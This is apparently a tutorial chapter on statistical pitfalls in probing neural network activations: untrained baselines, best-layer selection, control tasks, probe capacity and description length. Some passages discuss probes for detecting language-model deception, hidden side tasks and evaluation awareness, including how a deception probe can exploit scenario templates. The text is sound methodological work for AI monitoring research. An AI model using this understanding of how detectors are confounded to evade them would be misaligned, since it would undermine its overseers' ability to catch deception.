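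By the final layers, the real model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, so the trained layers clearly contributed something. But the paper describes the improvement as slight. The random networks' scores varied so little that even a slight improvement amounts to many standard deviations. Readers therefore need both the significance and the difference in $R^2$. Most of what the probe could predict was available from the embeddings, and comparing the score only with guessing would have led readers to attribute all of it to the model's later processing.

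### When accuracy stops changing during training

Untrained networks do not always score high. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) used probes to recognise elements of Python in the activations of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model that writes computer code. Wilam chose the prompts so that recognising a word would not be enough. For example, one set used "for" to begin a loop, and the other had it inside a comment, a string or a name. The probe read the activation at that word in both sets. With shuffled labels, the score was 0.50.

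On the untrained network, the median accuracy over 164 such elements was 0.653 when the probe read the residual stream. It was 0.802 when the probe read the units inside the MLP steps, although Wilam tested only 31 elements there. A null baseline therefore has to come from the same place in the network as the score it is compared with.

At the first saved checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, median probe accuracy in the residual stream was 0.998. By the end of pretraining, after nearly 500 times as much text, it was 0.999. The trained model clearly passes the comparison with an untrained one, but accuracy was by then too close to 1 to rank the elements, layers or checkpoints. AUROC didn't help, because its median was 1.000 at every trained checkpoint. A harder task, distinguishing a "for" that begins a loop from one inside a list comprehension (a compact way of building a list), didn't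 help either. The probe's margin, which measures how far examples lie from its decision boundary, kept changing. Its median rose from 3.2 in the untrained network to 13.8 at the first checkpoint and 16.5 at a later one, then fell to 14.8.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found the same pattern in OLMo-2 1B, an open model with published checkpoints. The probe classified sentences as morally loaded, such as "She betrayed the woman", or neutral, such as "She greeted the woman". Its average accuracy across the model's 16 layers was 0.586 before the model was trained, 0.942 after 4,000 training steps and 0.953 after 36,000.

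To see what changed after accuracy levelled off, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations until the probe's accuracy fell below 0.6. The noise required dropped from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. After correcting for the size of the activations, the figures were 13.8 and 15.0, so most of the apparent change disappeared. The same noise disturbs small activations more than large ones, so the uncorrected drop doesn't by itself show that the representation became more fragile.

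The corrected measure showed one difference that accuracy did not. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned copies of the model on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on ordinary prose. Probe accuracy was nearly the same for all three (0.74 to 0.75), but the copy trained on repeated statements tolerated less noise. Its difference from the fable copy was only just statistically significant.

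### Picking the best layer

Papers often train a probe at every layer and report the best score. Even if the activations contain no information about the labels, some layer will do better than 50% by luck. With 100 balanced test examples, the accuracy of a guessing probe has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05.$$

The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 40 layers of pure noise should therefore score about 0.50 + 2.16 × 0.05 = 0.608, or 61%. Any one layer has less than a 3% chance of reaching 60%, but the chance that at least one of the 40 does is about 68%.

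The table shows how the expected best score depends on the number of independent layers and the size of the test set.

| Independent layers | Best score, 100 test examples | Best score, 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 55% | 52% |
| 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 40 | 61% | 53% |

Other choices also add attempts. Trying three ways of combining tokens at each of 40 layers gives up to 120 attempts and raises the expected best score on 100 examples to about 63%.

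Real layers aren't independent. Each one adds to the same residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations and their probes tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the expected maximum score. For 15 models from a study by Chaudhary and colleagues, Noël estimated that each model's layers were equivalent to between 4.0 and 44.5 independent layers. The study had reported that evaluation awareness increases with model size. Picking the best layer accounted for 30% of the typical score, but this share barely depended on size, so subtracting it lowered the score's correlation with size only from 0.600 to 0.561.

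The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and measure the score on another, as Bajwa and Poesio did. If the activations contain only noise, the chosen layer's expected score on the new examples is 50% again. When there are too few examples for a separate set, the researcher can include the layer selection in the null baseline by shuffling the labels, training probes at all layers with the same shuffled labels, keeping the best score, and repeating this many times. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlation between layers, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate how many are independent.

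If a score is high enough, luck in choosing the layer can be ruled out without either remedy. With 100 examples in each class, as in the test by Heidari and colleagues, the AUROC of a noise probe has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 80 independent layers would then be expected to reach only about 0.60 by chance, so this kind of luck can't explain scores above 0.7. However, an untrained network could still score as high, or the scores could reflect a difference in format between chat messages and benchmark questions.

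Claims about which layer is best need more caution than claims about the best score. Manek reported that the depth of the best layer shifts with model size. When Noël resampled the test examples, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the network's depth, and in one case across 83%, because many layers had nearly the same score. The shift with model size may be real, but a single best layer per model is too unstable to show it.

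## Building control tasks and measuring selectivity

Activations preserve word identity even in an untrained network, so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn that "table" is a noun and "quickly" an adverb, whether or not the model groups words in this way. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares the model to a camera. A neural network can learn to label the objects in the camera's photographs, but this doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise them. Control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise a label for each word.

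### One random label for each word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. The method has four steps.

1. For each different word in the data, draw one of the 45 labels at random. Hewitt and Liang drew common labels more often, so that the random labels had about the same frequencies as the real ones.
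2. Give every occurrence of the word that label, in the training and test sentences alike. If "table" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
3. Train the same type of probe on the same activations to predict the random labels.
4. Subtract the control accuracy from the accuracy on the real task:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}.$$

No model can have learned the random labels in advance, so the probe can predict a word's label only by identifying the word and applying the label it memorised in training. For words that never occurred in training, it can only guess. If 95% of the words in the test sentences also occurred in the training sentences, and guesses are correct 10% of the time, the highest expected control accuracy is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.955.

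### What the probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two LSTM layers. Researchers still use their method. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 12 properties of words at 19 points in the training of two more recent models. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer, in percent.

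| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Network with one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, and it also got 92.8% of the random labels right, so the extra accuracy could easily come from memorising words. Even the linear probe learned 71.2% of the random labels. Selectivity measures how much the probe could have memorised, but not how much of its 97.2% accuracy on the real task came from memorisation.

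Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting their probes' complexity. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular at the time, but it slightly lowered the probe's selectivity on this task. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also helped, probably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to learn a list of words. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised selectivity at the right strength. Stopping training early made little difference.

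Hewitt and Liang's other task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. In the control, each word was randomly assigned one of three rules, so that it always attached to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, for a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words, reached 89.0% and 82.4%, for a selectivity of 6.6. The most selective probe is not always the best choice, however. Networks remained the most accurate on this task even after Hewitt and Liang adjusted them for selectivity, so the bilinear probe may miss some of the grammatical information.

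The part-of-speech probes also made different mistakes. The network often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did this much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network detected the final "s" and the proper noun separately and combined them itself. If so, some of its answers reflect the probe's own computation more than what ELMo encodes. But the network was better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment".

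### How selectivity reversed the order of ELMo's layers

Several earlier studies found that probes tag words by part of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Network: accuracy | Network: selectivity |
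|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, accuracy is 0.6 points higher on layer 1 than on layer 2, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2. Layer 1 is closer to the input, so individual words may be easier to identify there, which would help a probe memorise each word's usual part of speech. That could explain layer 1's higher accuracy even if it doesn't represent grammar any better. According to the blog post, the result doesn't confirm this explanation and only reopens the question of whether layer 1 represents grammar better.

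The network probe scored 0.1 points lower on layer 2 than on the untrained LSTM, but random labels were harder to memorise from layer 2. The probe therefore probably relied on something other than word identity to reach nearly the same accuracy there. Accuracy alone would suggest that training had contributed nothing.

### What makes a control valid

The labels in a control task have to be assigned at random, or the model might already have learned them. They also need structure, meaning that each label is determined by something the probe can detect, such as the word. Whatever determines the labels must occur in both the training set and the test set, because otherwise memorising the training labels doesn't help at test time.

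Plain label shuffling makes labels random but, unlike a control task, doesn't give each word a consistent label. If "table" occurs 50 times in the training sentences of a control task, all 50 occurrences have the same label, and a probe that has memorised it will be right when "table" appears in the test set. If the labels are instead shuffled over all occurrences, the 50 have a mixture of labels, and memorising them doesn't help on the test set. A powerful probe may memorise every training example and still score no better than chance on new ones, so its test accuracy on shuffled labels cannot show whether it is good at memorising.

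Published definitions don't always separate the two procedures. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which fits both. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained a probe to predict whether two countries share a border, and shuffled the labels to make a control. Across five language models and one set of word vectors, accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.87 on the real labels and between 0.49 and 0.52 on the shuffled ones. The reported selectivity of 0.30 to 0.37 is therefore little more than accuracy minus chance. Countries recur in many pairs, so a probe could have learned that Russia has many neighbours and Japan has none, and the shuffled labels could not reveal this.

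A structured control can also fail if no input appears in both the training and test data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. It scored the probes by five-fold cross-validation, and its control gave each question a fixed random answer from A to D. If each question appears in only one fold, memorising its answer never helps, and control accuracy should stay near 25% however powerful the probe is. Memorising questions couldn't have raised the real score either, so the split had already removed the problem the control was meant to measure.

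Some researchers choose such a split on purpose. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". No word appeared in more than one of their training, validation and test sets, so they saw no need for a control task. Where the data allow it, such a split is better than a control task because it prevents memorisation instead of measuring it. But it only prevents memorisation of the unit used to split the data. Different words can still share an ending or a token, which a probe could memorise.

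Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity for two grammatical properties, the distance from a word to the word it depends on and the word's depth in the sentence structure. Both vary from sentence to sentence, whereas the control label depends only on the word and can be easier to predict. For some other properties, selectivity was above 1. Wang and colleagues measured these with $R^2$, which cannot exceed 1, so the control score must have been below 0. Some of these controls assigned a random value to each sequence of two or three tokens. Many such sequences in a test set will not have occurred in training, so the probe cannot predict their values, and the resulting high selectivity reflects the control more than the model.

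### Does control accuracy measure only the probe?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised an objection in *Probing via Prompting* after two checks gave opposite results. They trained a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, to make GPT-2 output the label as its next token, instead of training a separate classifier. They compared this method with two ordinary probes on part-of-speech tagging, using both the pretrained GPT-2 and a version with random weights. The table gives accuracies in percent.

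| Method | Pretrained, real task | Pretrained, control | Selectivity | Random weights, real task | Random weights, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Small neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On a model with random weights, prompting barely beat the 12.6% accuracy of always choosing the most common label, so it seems to learn very little by itself. But it had the lowest selectivity on the pretrained model, which would normally mean it learns the most by itself.

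Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks. If the model cannot contain the random labels, control accuracy should depend only on the probe and be about the same for any activations. But it fell sharply when they switched to random weights, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the small network, so it also depends on the representation.

Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe, which limits its use more than it invalidates the measure. The random labels are absent from the model, but the probe still has to recognise the words, and some activations make that easier than others. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on this difference. With the same linear probe, control accuracy was 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. Selectivity can therefore show which of two probes memorises more easily from the same activations, but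 it isn't a fixed property of a type of probe. A researcher who compares layers or models should report both accuracies, because low selectivity can come from a high score on the control task or a low score on the real one. Logistic regression on the random GPT-2 had a selectivity of only 3.1 and was poor at both tasks.

In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe's control accuracy was highest on the untrained LSTM, at 75.7%, the opposite of what happened with GPT-2. This may be because their untrained LSTM kept ELMo's trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's parameters.

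Prompting is also an unusual probe because the pretrained model does part of the work. The prefix steers all the later layers, which may help it to memorise words when those layers are trained and leave it nearly powerless when they are random. Its 74.5% on the control is then a real warning that the method can memorise. Its poor result with random weights answers a different question, whether the method could have done well without the model's training. (Description length, a later measure applied to the same tasks, instead counts the cost of the probe directly.)

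### Controls for position in a chain of thought

Many current probes have a recurring unit other than the word. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to a probe of a model's step-by-step reasoning. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 sets of reasoning questions and saved the activations at each token of the reasoning. They then asked each question again, this time for only the answer, and replaced the activation at the end of this prompt with a saved one. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the saved activation "recovering", and otherwise "failed".

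A linear probe predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. Splitting the data by question prevented the probe from memorising individual questions. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, and the same token positions occur across questions, so a probe could score well by inferring a token's position and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to test this.

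- The origin control gives each position a fixed random label, the same for all questions in a set. The probe can predict it only by recognising the position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, but which questions succeed becomes random.

| Average over 25 sets of questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
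|---|---|---|
| AUROC with real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity, origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUROC, within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can recognise positions to some extent. The within-position control shows that this helps very little with the actual labels, raising the AUROC only about 0.03 to 0.05 above chance. This control also shuffles labels, but unlike plain shuffling, it preserves everything that position predicts and breaks only the remaining connection between labels and activations.

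Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but that doesn't make every probe convincing. On questions about causal judgement, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042. Its control must have scored 0.482, slightly below chance, so much of the probe's small selectivity comes from the control's low score. Both controls also account only for position. For example, if activations just after an equals sign recover the answer more often, a probe could use the sign, and both controls might miss it.

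When Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on the other sets of questions, they kept only the within-position control. The random labels in the origin control differ between sets, so a probe that has memorised one set's labels has no advantage on another set.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used a similar shuffle for small models that track how deeply brackets are nested. It swapped whole sequences of labels between texts, which preserved how often each depth occurs at each position. The control probes scored about 0.24, the same as predicting from position alone, while guessing evenly among the 11 depths would score 0.09. Probes trained on the real labels scored 1.000. Jiang calls the difference between the real and control scores selectivity, although this control measures how well position predicts depth rather than how much a probe can memorise.

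### A recipe for a deception probe

Datasets for deception probes often contain many variations on a few scenarios, such as a car seller who hides a fault or a librarian who answers a question about opening hours. If some scenarios lead to deception more often than others, a probe can gain accuracy by detecting the scenario. The following procedure tests whether a probe does this.

1. List what recurs across the transcripts, such as scenario templates, characters and system prompts. The steps below use templates.
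2. Split the transcripts at random, so that every template occurs in both the training and test sets, and train the probe on the real labels.
3. Draw a random label for each template, give it to all the template's transcripts and train the same probe again. Repeat with several draws, since a single draw over a few dozen templates can be unusually easy or hard.
4. Shuffle the real labels within each template, separately in the training and test sets, and train again.
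5. Return to the real labels, train on some templates and test on others. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* takes this precaution by leaving entire types of scenario out of training.

Suppose a researcher has 40 templates with 50 transcripts each. In half of the templates, 80% of the transcripts are deceptive, and in the other half, only 20% are. Someone who knew only each transcript's template could classify 80% of the transcripts correctly. The table shows invented results for a linear probe.

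| Labels | Test templates also in training? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Yes | 0.91 |
| Real, shuffled over all transcripts | Yes | 0.50 |
| Random, one for each template | Yes | 0.96 |
| Real, shuffled within each template | Yes | 0.79 |
| Real | No | 0.74 |

A researcher who used plain shuffling as the only control would report that the probe beats it by 0.41. The probe scores 0.96 on the template labels, so it can recognise templates almost perfectly, and its selectivity is 0.91 − 0.96 = −0.05. This doesn't prove that it relied on templates for the real task, because a template is easier to recognise than deception. The within-template shuffle is more informative because it leaves an advantage of 0.91 − 0.79 = 0.12, which the probe can gain only by distinguishing honest from deceptive transcripts of the same scenario.

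Accuracy drops from 0.91 to 0.74 on new templates. Part of the drop is probably because the probe can no longer use differences in the templates' rates of deception, though the new scenarios may also be harder. The 0.74 figure is more relevant for a detector that will be used in unfamiliar situations. Random template labels would not help measure selectivity on this split, because the probe would not have been trained on the test templates' labels and would score about 0.50 whatever its capacity.

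## Accounting for probe capacity and the effort of extraction

A probe's capacity is how many different labellings that type of probe can fit, and a linear probe has more capacity than its simple formula suggests. If a model's activations have 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can normally separate up to 4,097 training examples perfectly, even with random labels. Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probe on about 490 transcripts, using a model with activations of this size. Perfect accuracy on those transcripts would not have been evidence that the activations contained anything about deception, so only scores on new examples count. Researchers disagree about whether to limit a probe's capacity or to use the most accurate probe they can train.

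### Cover's counting result

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of $p$ points a linear classifier with $N$ adjustable parameters can fit. A linear probe on $d$ coordinates has $d$ weights and a constant, so $N = d + 1$. The result assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a plane lying on one line.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first $p$ points that the classifier can fit. If some boundary that fits it also passes through the new point, a small nudge puts that point on either side, so this labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so the number of labellings $C$ satisfies

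$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad C(p, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{k}.$$

For the four corners of a square, $N = 3$ and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. No straight line can fit the other two, in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR), because a corner is positive when exactly one of its two coordinates is high.

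The formula gives all $2^p$ labellings when $p$ is no larger than $N$, and exactly half of them when $p = 2N$. With thousands of coordinates, the fraction falls abruptly around $p = 2N$. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can fit about 99.95% of the labellings of 7,900 points, half of those of 8,194 points and 0.05% of those of 8,500.

Many probing datasets are far below this limit. A penalty on large weights reduces what the probe can fit in practice, but Cover's count shows that a linear probe isn't automatically a weak one. Non-linear probes have even more capacity. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) used two kinds of probe to predict an AI agent's memory decisions. The linear probe had 4,097 parameters, and the small neural network, with 256 hidden units, had 1,049,089.

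### When a non-linear probe does better

Suppose a model represents two features separately, such as whether a statement is false and whether the user has asked for fiction. A researcher labels an example positive when exactly one of the two is present. A linear probe scores no better than chance on this XOR pattern, while a neural network probe can reach 100% by combining the features itself. That accuracy would not show that the model had combined them.

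Researchers trained a language model on moves in Othello, a board game in which black and white take turns. They could decode the colour of the piece on each square with non-linear probes but not with linear ones. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked when the labels were "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A piece's colour is the XOR of whose piece it is and whose turn it is, which the non-linear probe could compute. The linear probe had failed because the researchers' labels did not match how the model represented the board.

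Barez and colleagues advise researchers to prefer simple probes where possible and to be cautious when only a non-linear probe succeeds. But a low linear score is also hard to interpret. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied language models playing games with hidden information. In one game, most players know a secret word, and the researchers tried to read that word by comparing the activations with the model's own vectors for the candidate words. This was less accurate than asking the model, so the model had information that this simple method missed.

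Sobotka and colleagues' other probes predicted hidden facts such as an opponent's type. To check that the model and not the probe had inferred these facts, they trained the same kind of linear predictor directly on the game information in the prompt. This predictor did nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is nearly the same as how often the opponent has chosen each action. It stayed near chance for the opponent's type and for the Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both are non-linear functions of the information in the prompt, so a linear probe could not have computed them from that information by itself.

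Extra probe capacity is useful for monitoring if it improves detection on new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four types of probe and tested them on AI agents carrying out hidden side tasks. On most of the larger models, the AUROCs of the four types were within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes scored 0.89, small neural networks 0.94, and two more elaborate designs 0.98. Only the increase from 0.89 to 0.94 isolates the effect of capacity, because the elaborate designs also combined activations from many tokens and layers. A developer who wants to detect hidden side tasks has good reason to use the designs that scored 0.98. However, that score is weaker evidence about how the model represents deception, because more of the computation may happen in the probe.

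### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that simple probes are better. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations $X$ and the label $Y$, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

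Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, or the average number of bits of uncertainty about a label before seeing the activations. It is 1 bit for two equally common labels. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate $H(Y \mid X)$ directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy on new examples, measured in bits, can't be lower than it except by sampling luck. Therefore

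$$I(Y;X) \ge H(Y) - \text{cross-entropy of the probe}.$$

Suppose a linear probe for balanced labels has a cross-entropy of 0.45 bits. The activations then contain at least 0.55 bits of information about each label. If a neural network reaches 0.30 bits, the bound rises to 0.70. Both statements are true, but the second is closer to the real amount, so on this view researchers should always use the probe with the lowest cross-entropy. (Cross-entropy also rises when a probe's probabilities are badly calibrated, which doesn't affect AUROC.)

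Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a probe learning the task is no different from the activations encoding the answer. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words to learn a language. Hewitt and Liang had preferred a linear probe partly because a neural network probe often mislabelled words such as "Systems". Pimentel and colleagues reply that the neural network probe made fewer mistakes overall, so choosing the linear one would mean misreading the model more often.

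One study estimated how much information a multilingual version of BERT contains about parts of speech in 11 languages. In English, the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, which the best probe on BERT's activations reduced to 0.23 bits. With fastText, a set of word vectors that ignores context, 0.39 bits remained, so BERT's advantage was only 0.16 bits. In Turkish, 0.36 bits remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, which would mean that BERT contained less information. That should be impossible, because the word can in principle be worked out from BERT's activation and then looked up in fastText. The probes had too little data to learn this, so even the best available probe can underestimate the information by enough to reverse a comparison.

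### Why containing information is a weak claim

The same argument leads to a problem that Pimentel and colleagues point out themselves. A model computes its activations from the text, and no calculation can add information about a label that its input lacked. This rule is called the data-processing inequality. If every text also produces different activations, someone with enough computing power could recover the text from them, so nothing is lost either. With $S$ for the text and $X$ for its activations,

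$$I(Y;S) = I(Y;X).$$

Activations therefore contain exactly as much information about deception, harmfulness or grammar as the text does. A perfect probe would measure how well the text predicts the label and would reveal nothing about the model.

In 2020, researchers could only assume that different texts always produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved it for the usual kind of language model in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. When the initial weights are random, the probability that two prompts give the same activation at the last token is zero, and ordinary training preserves this. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with matching activations. Rounding the numbers more coarsely, as many developers do to save memory, can break the guarantee.

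Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts exactly from the activations at one layer. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and repeats the search for the next position. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that there is a single correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

Because the proof also covers random weights, an untrained network contains as much information about any label as a trained one. Mutual information therefore can't show whether training contributed anything, which is usually what researchers want to know.

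The equality applies to one model with fixed weights. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal tests, the text alone doesn't distinguish one model's lie from another's true denial. The activations also depend on each model's weights, and in one such comparison a probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and they ask researchers to define ease of extraction precisely. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends comparing a probe's cross-entropy with that of a randomised control. It argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent for this purpose.

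### Information that a given type of probe can use

One definition of ease of extraction limits the computation available to whoever is extracting the information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages. They contain all the information in the original messages, but a reader who can't break the code can't use it. Decryption makes the messages useful to that reader, even though it adds no mutual information.

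To express this, Xu and colleagues choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. They define usable information as the reduction in uncertainty that the best member of the family can achieve:

$$U_{\mathcal{V}} = h_0 - h_X, \qquad h_X = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \big[\text{average of } -\log_2 f(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term, $h_0$, is the lowest cross-entropy the family can reach without access to the activations, and the second is the lowest it can reach with them. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For linear regression with a fixed amount of noise, it equals $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the target, so the $R^2$ of a linear probe measures a kind of usable information.

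In the XOR example, a balanced label has 0 bits of usable information for linear probes and 1 bit for neural networks. Both numbers are correct, but they mean little unless the probe family is specified. Usable information can also increase from one layer to the next, because a layer can turn an XOR of two features into a direction that a linear probe can read. We can then say that the model has transformed the information in the text.

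Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples, though complex probe families need more data. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also uses a version of usable information for single examples. If the labels are balanced and a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that example contributes 1 + log₂ 0.9 = 0.85 bits. If the probe gives it 0.1, the example contributes −2.32 bits, so ignoring the activations would have been better for that example. Strongly negative examples may be mislabeled, so they are worth rereading.

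The definition doesn't specify which family to choose. It also doesn't account for how many examples the probe needs to find the right member of the family. A property that a linear probe can learn from 10 examples counts the same as one that takes 10,000.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

A researcher can try probes at many levels of complexity instead of choosing one family. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, argue that judging by accuracy alone favours complex probes, while judging by simplicity alone favours representations that merely identify the word. They plot the accuracy of many probes against their complexity. The probes that no other probe beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. The area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises how well a representation does across the whole range of complexity.

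"Pareto Probing" (Pimentel et al., 2020) measures probe complexity in several ways. For linear probes, it uses the rank of the weight matrix, which limits how many directions the probe can read, and a related measure of the size of the weights. For neural networks, it shuffles the training labels and measures how many the network can memorise. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, this test measures memorisation on the training set.

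In part-of-speech tagging, fastText and vectors that only identify the word beat BERT at every level of probe complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In English, a lookup table of words and their labels was already correct 86% of the time, so context could add little. *Pareto Probing* therefore turned to dependency parsing, which requires the probe to work out how all the words in a sentence depend on each other. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. In Marathi, BERT's 0.25 was slightly below fastText's 0.27.

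An easy task can hide a real difference between representations, whatever measure the researcher uses. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues also warn against reporting only the hypervolume, because it reduces the curve to a single number again.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one quantity, the description length. If Alice and Bob both have the activations of $n$ examples but only Alice has the labels, the description length is the number of bits she must send for Bob to recover all the labels.

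With $K$ possible labels and no probe, Alice uses the uniform code, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits per label, or $n \log_2 K$ in total. If Bob already had a trained probe $p$, Alice would need only $-\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits for each label, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must include the bits needed to give it to him. If those bits weren't counted, Alice could use a probe that had memorised every label and send almost nothing.

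The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, a distribution of likely weights. Training produces a second distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for those that can be approximate. With weights $w$ drawn from $\beta$, the length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\log_2 \frac{\beta(w)}{\alpha(w)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_w\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_i \mid x_i)}\right].$$

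The first term measures how far $\beta$ is from the prior and gives the code length for the probe. The second gives the code length for the labels once Bob has the probe. Voita and Titov's prior favours weights of zero, so training also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

The online code never sends any weights. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels with the uniform code. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If there are $S$ blocks and $q_j$ is the probe trained on everything before block $j$, the length is

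$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in \text{block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

Each probe is scored on labels it has not seen, so memorising earlier labels helps only if what it memorised applies to later ones. Voita and Titov begin with 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount at each step. This code is easier to use than the variational one because it needs only an ordinary probe, trained several times.

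### A small online-code calculation

Suppose a researcher has 800 transcripts and two properties to probe for, each with two balanced labels. The table gives invented cross-entropies for each block.

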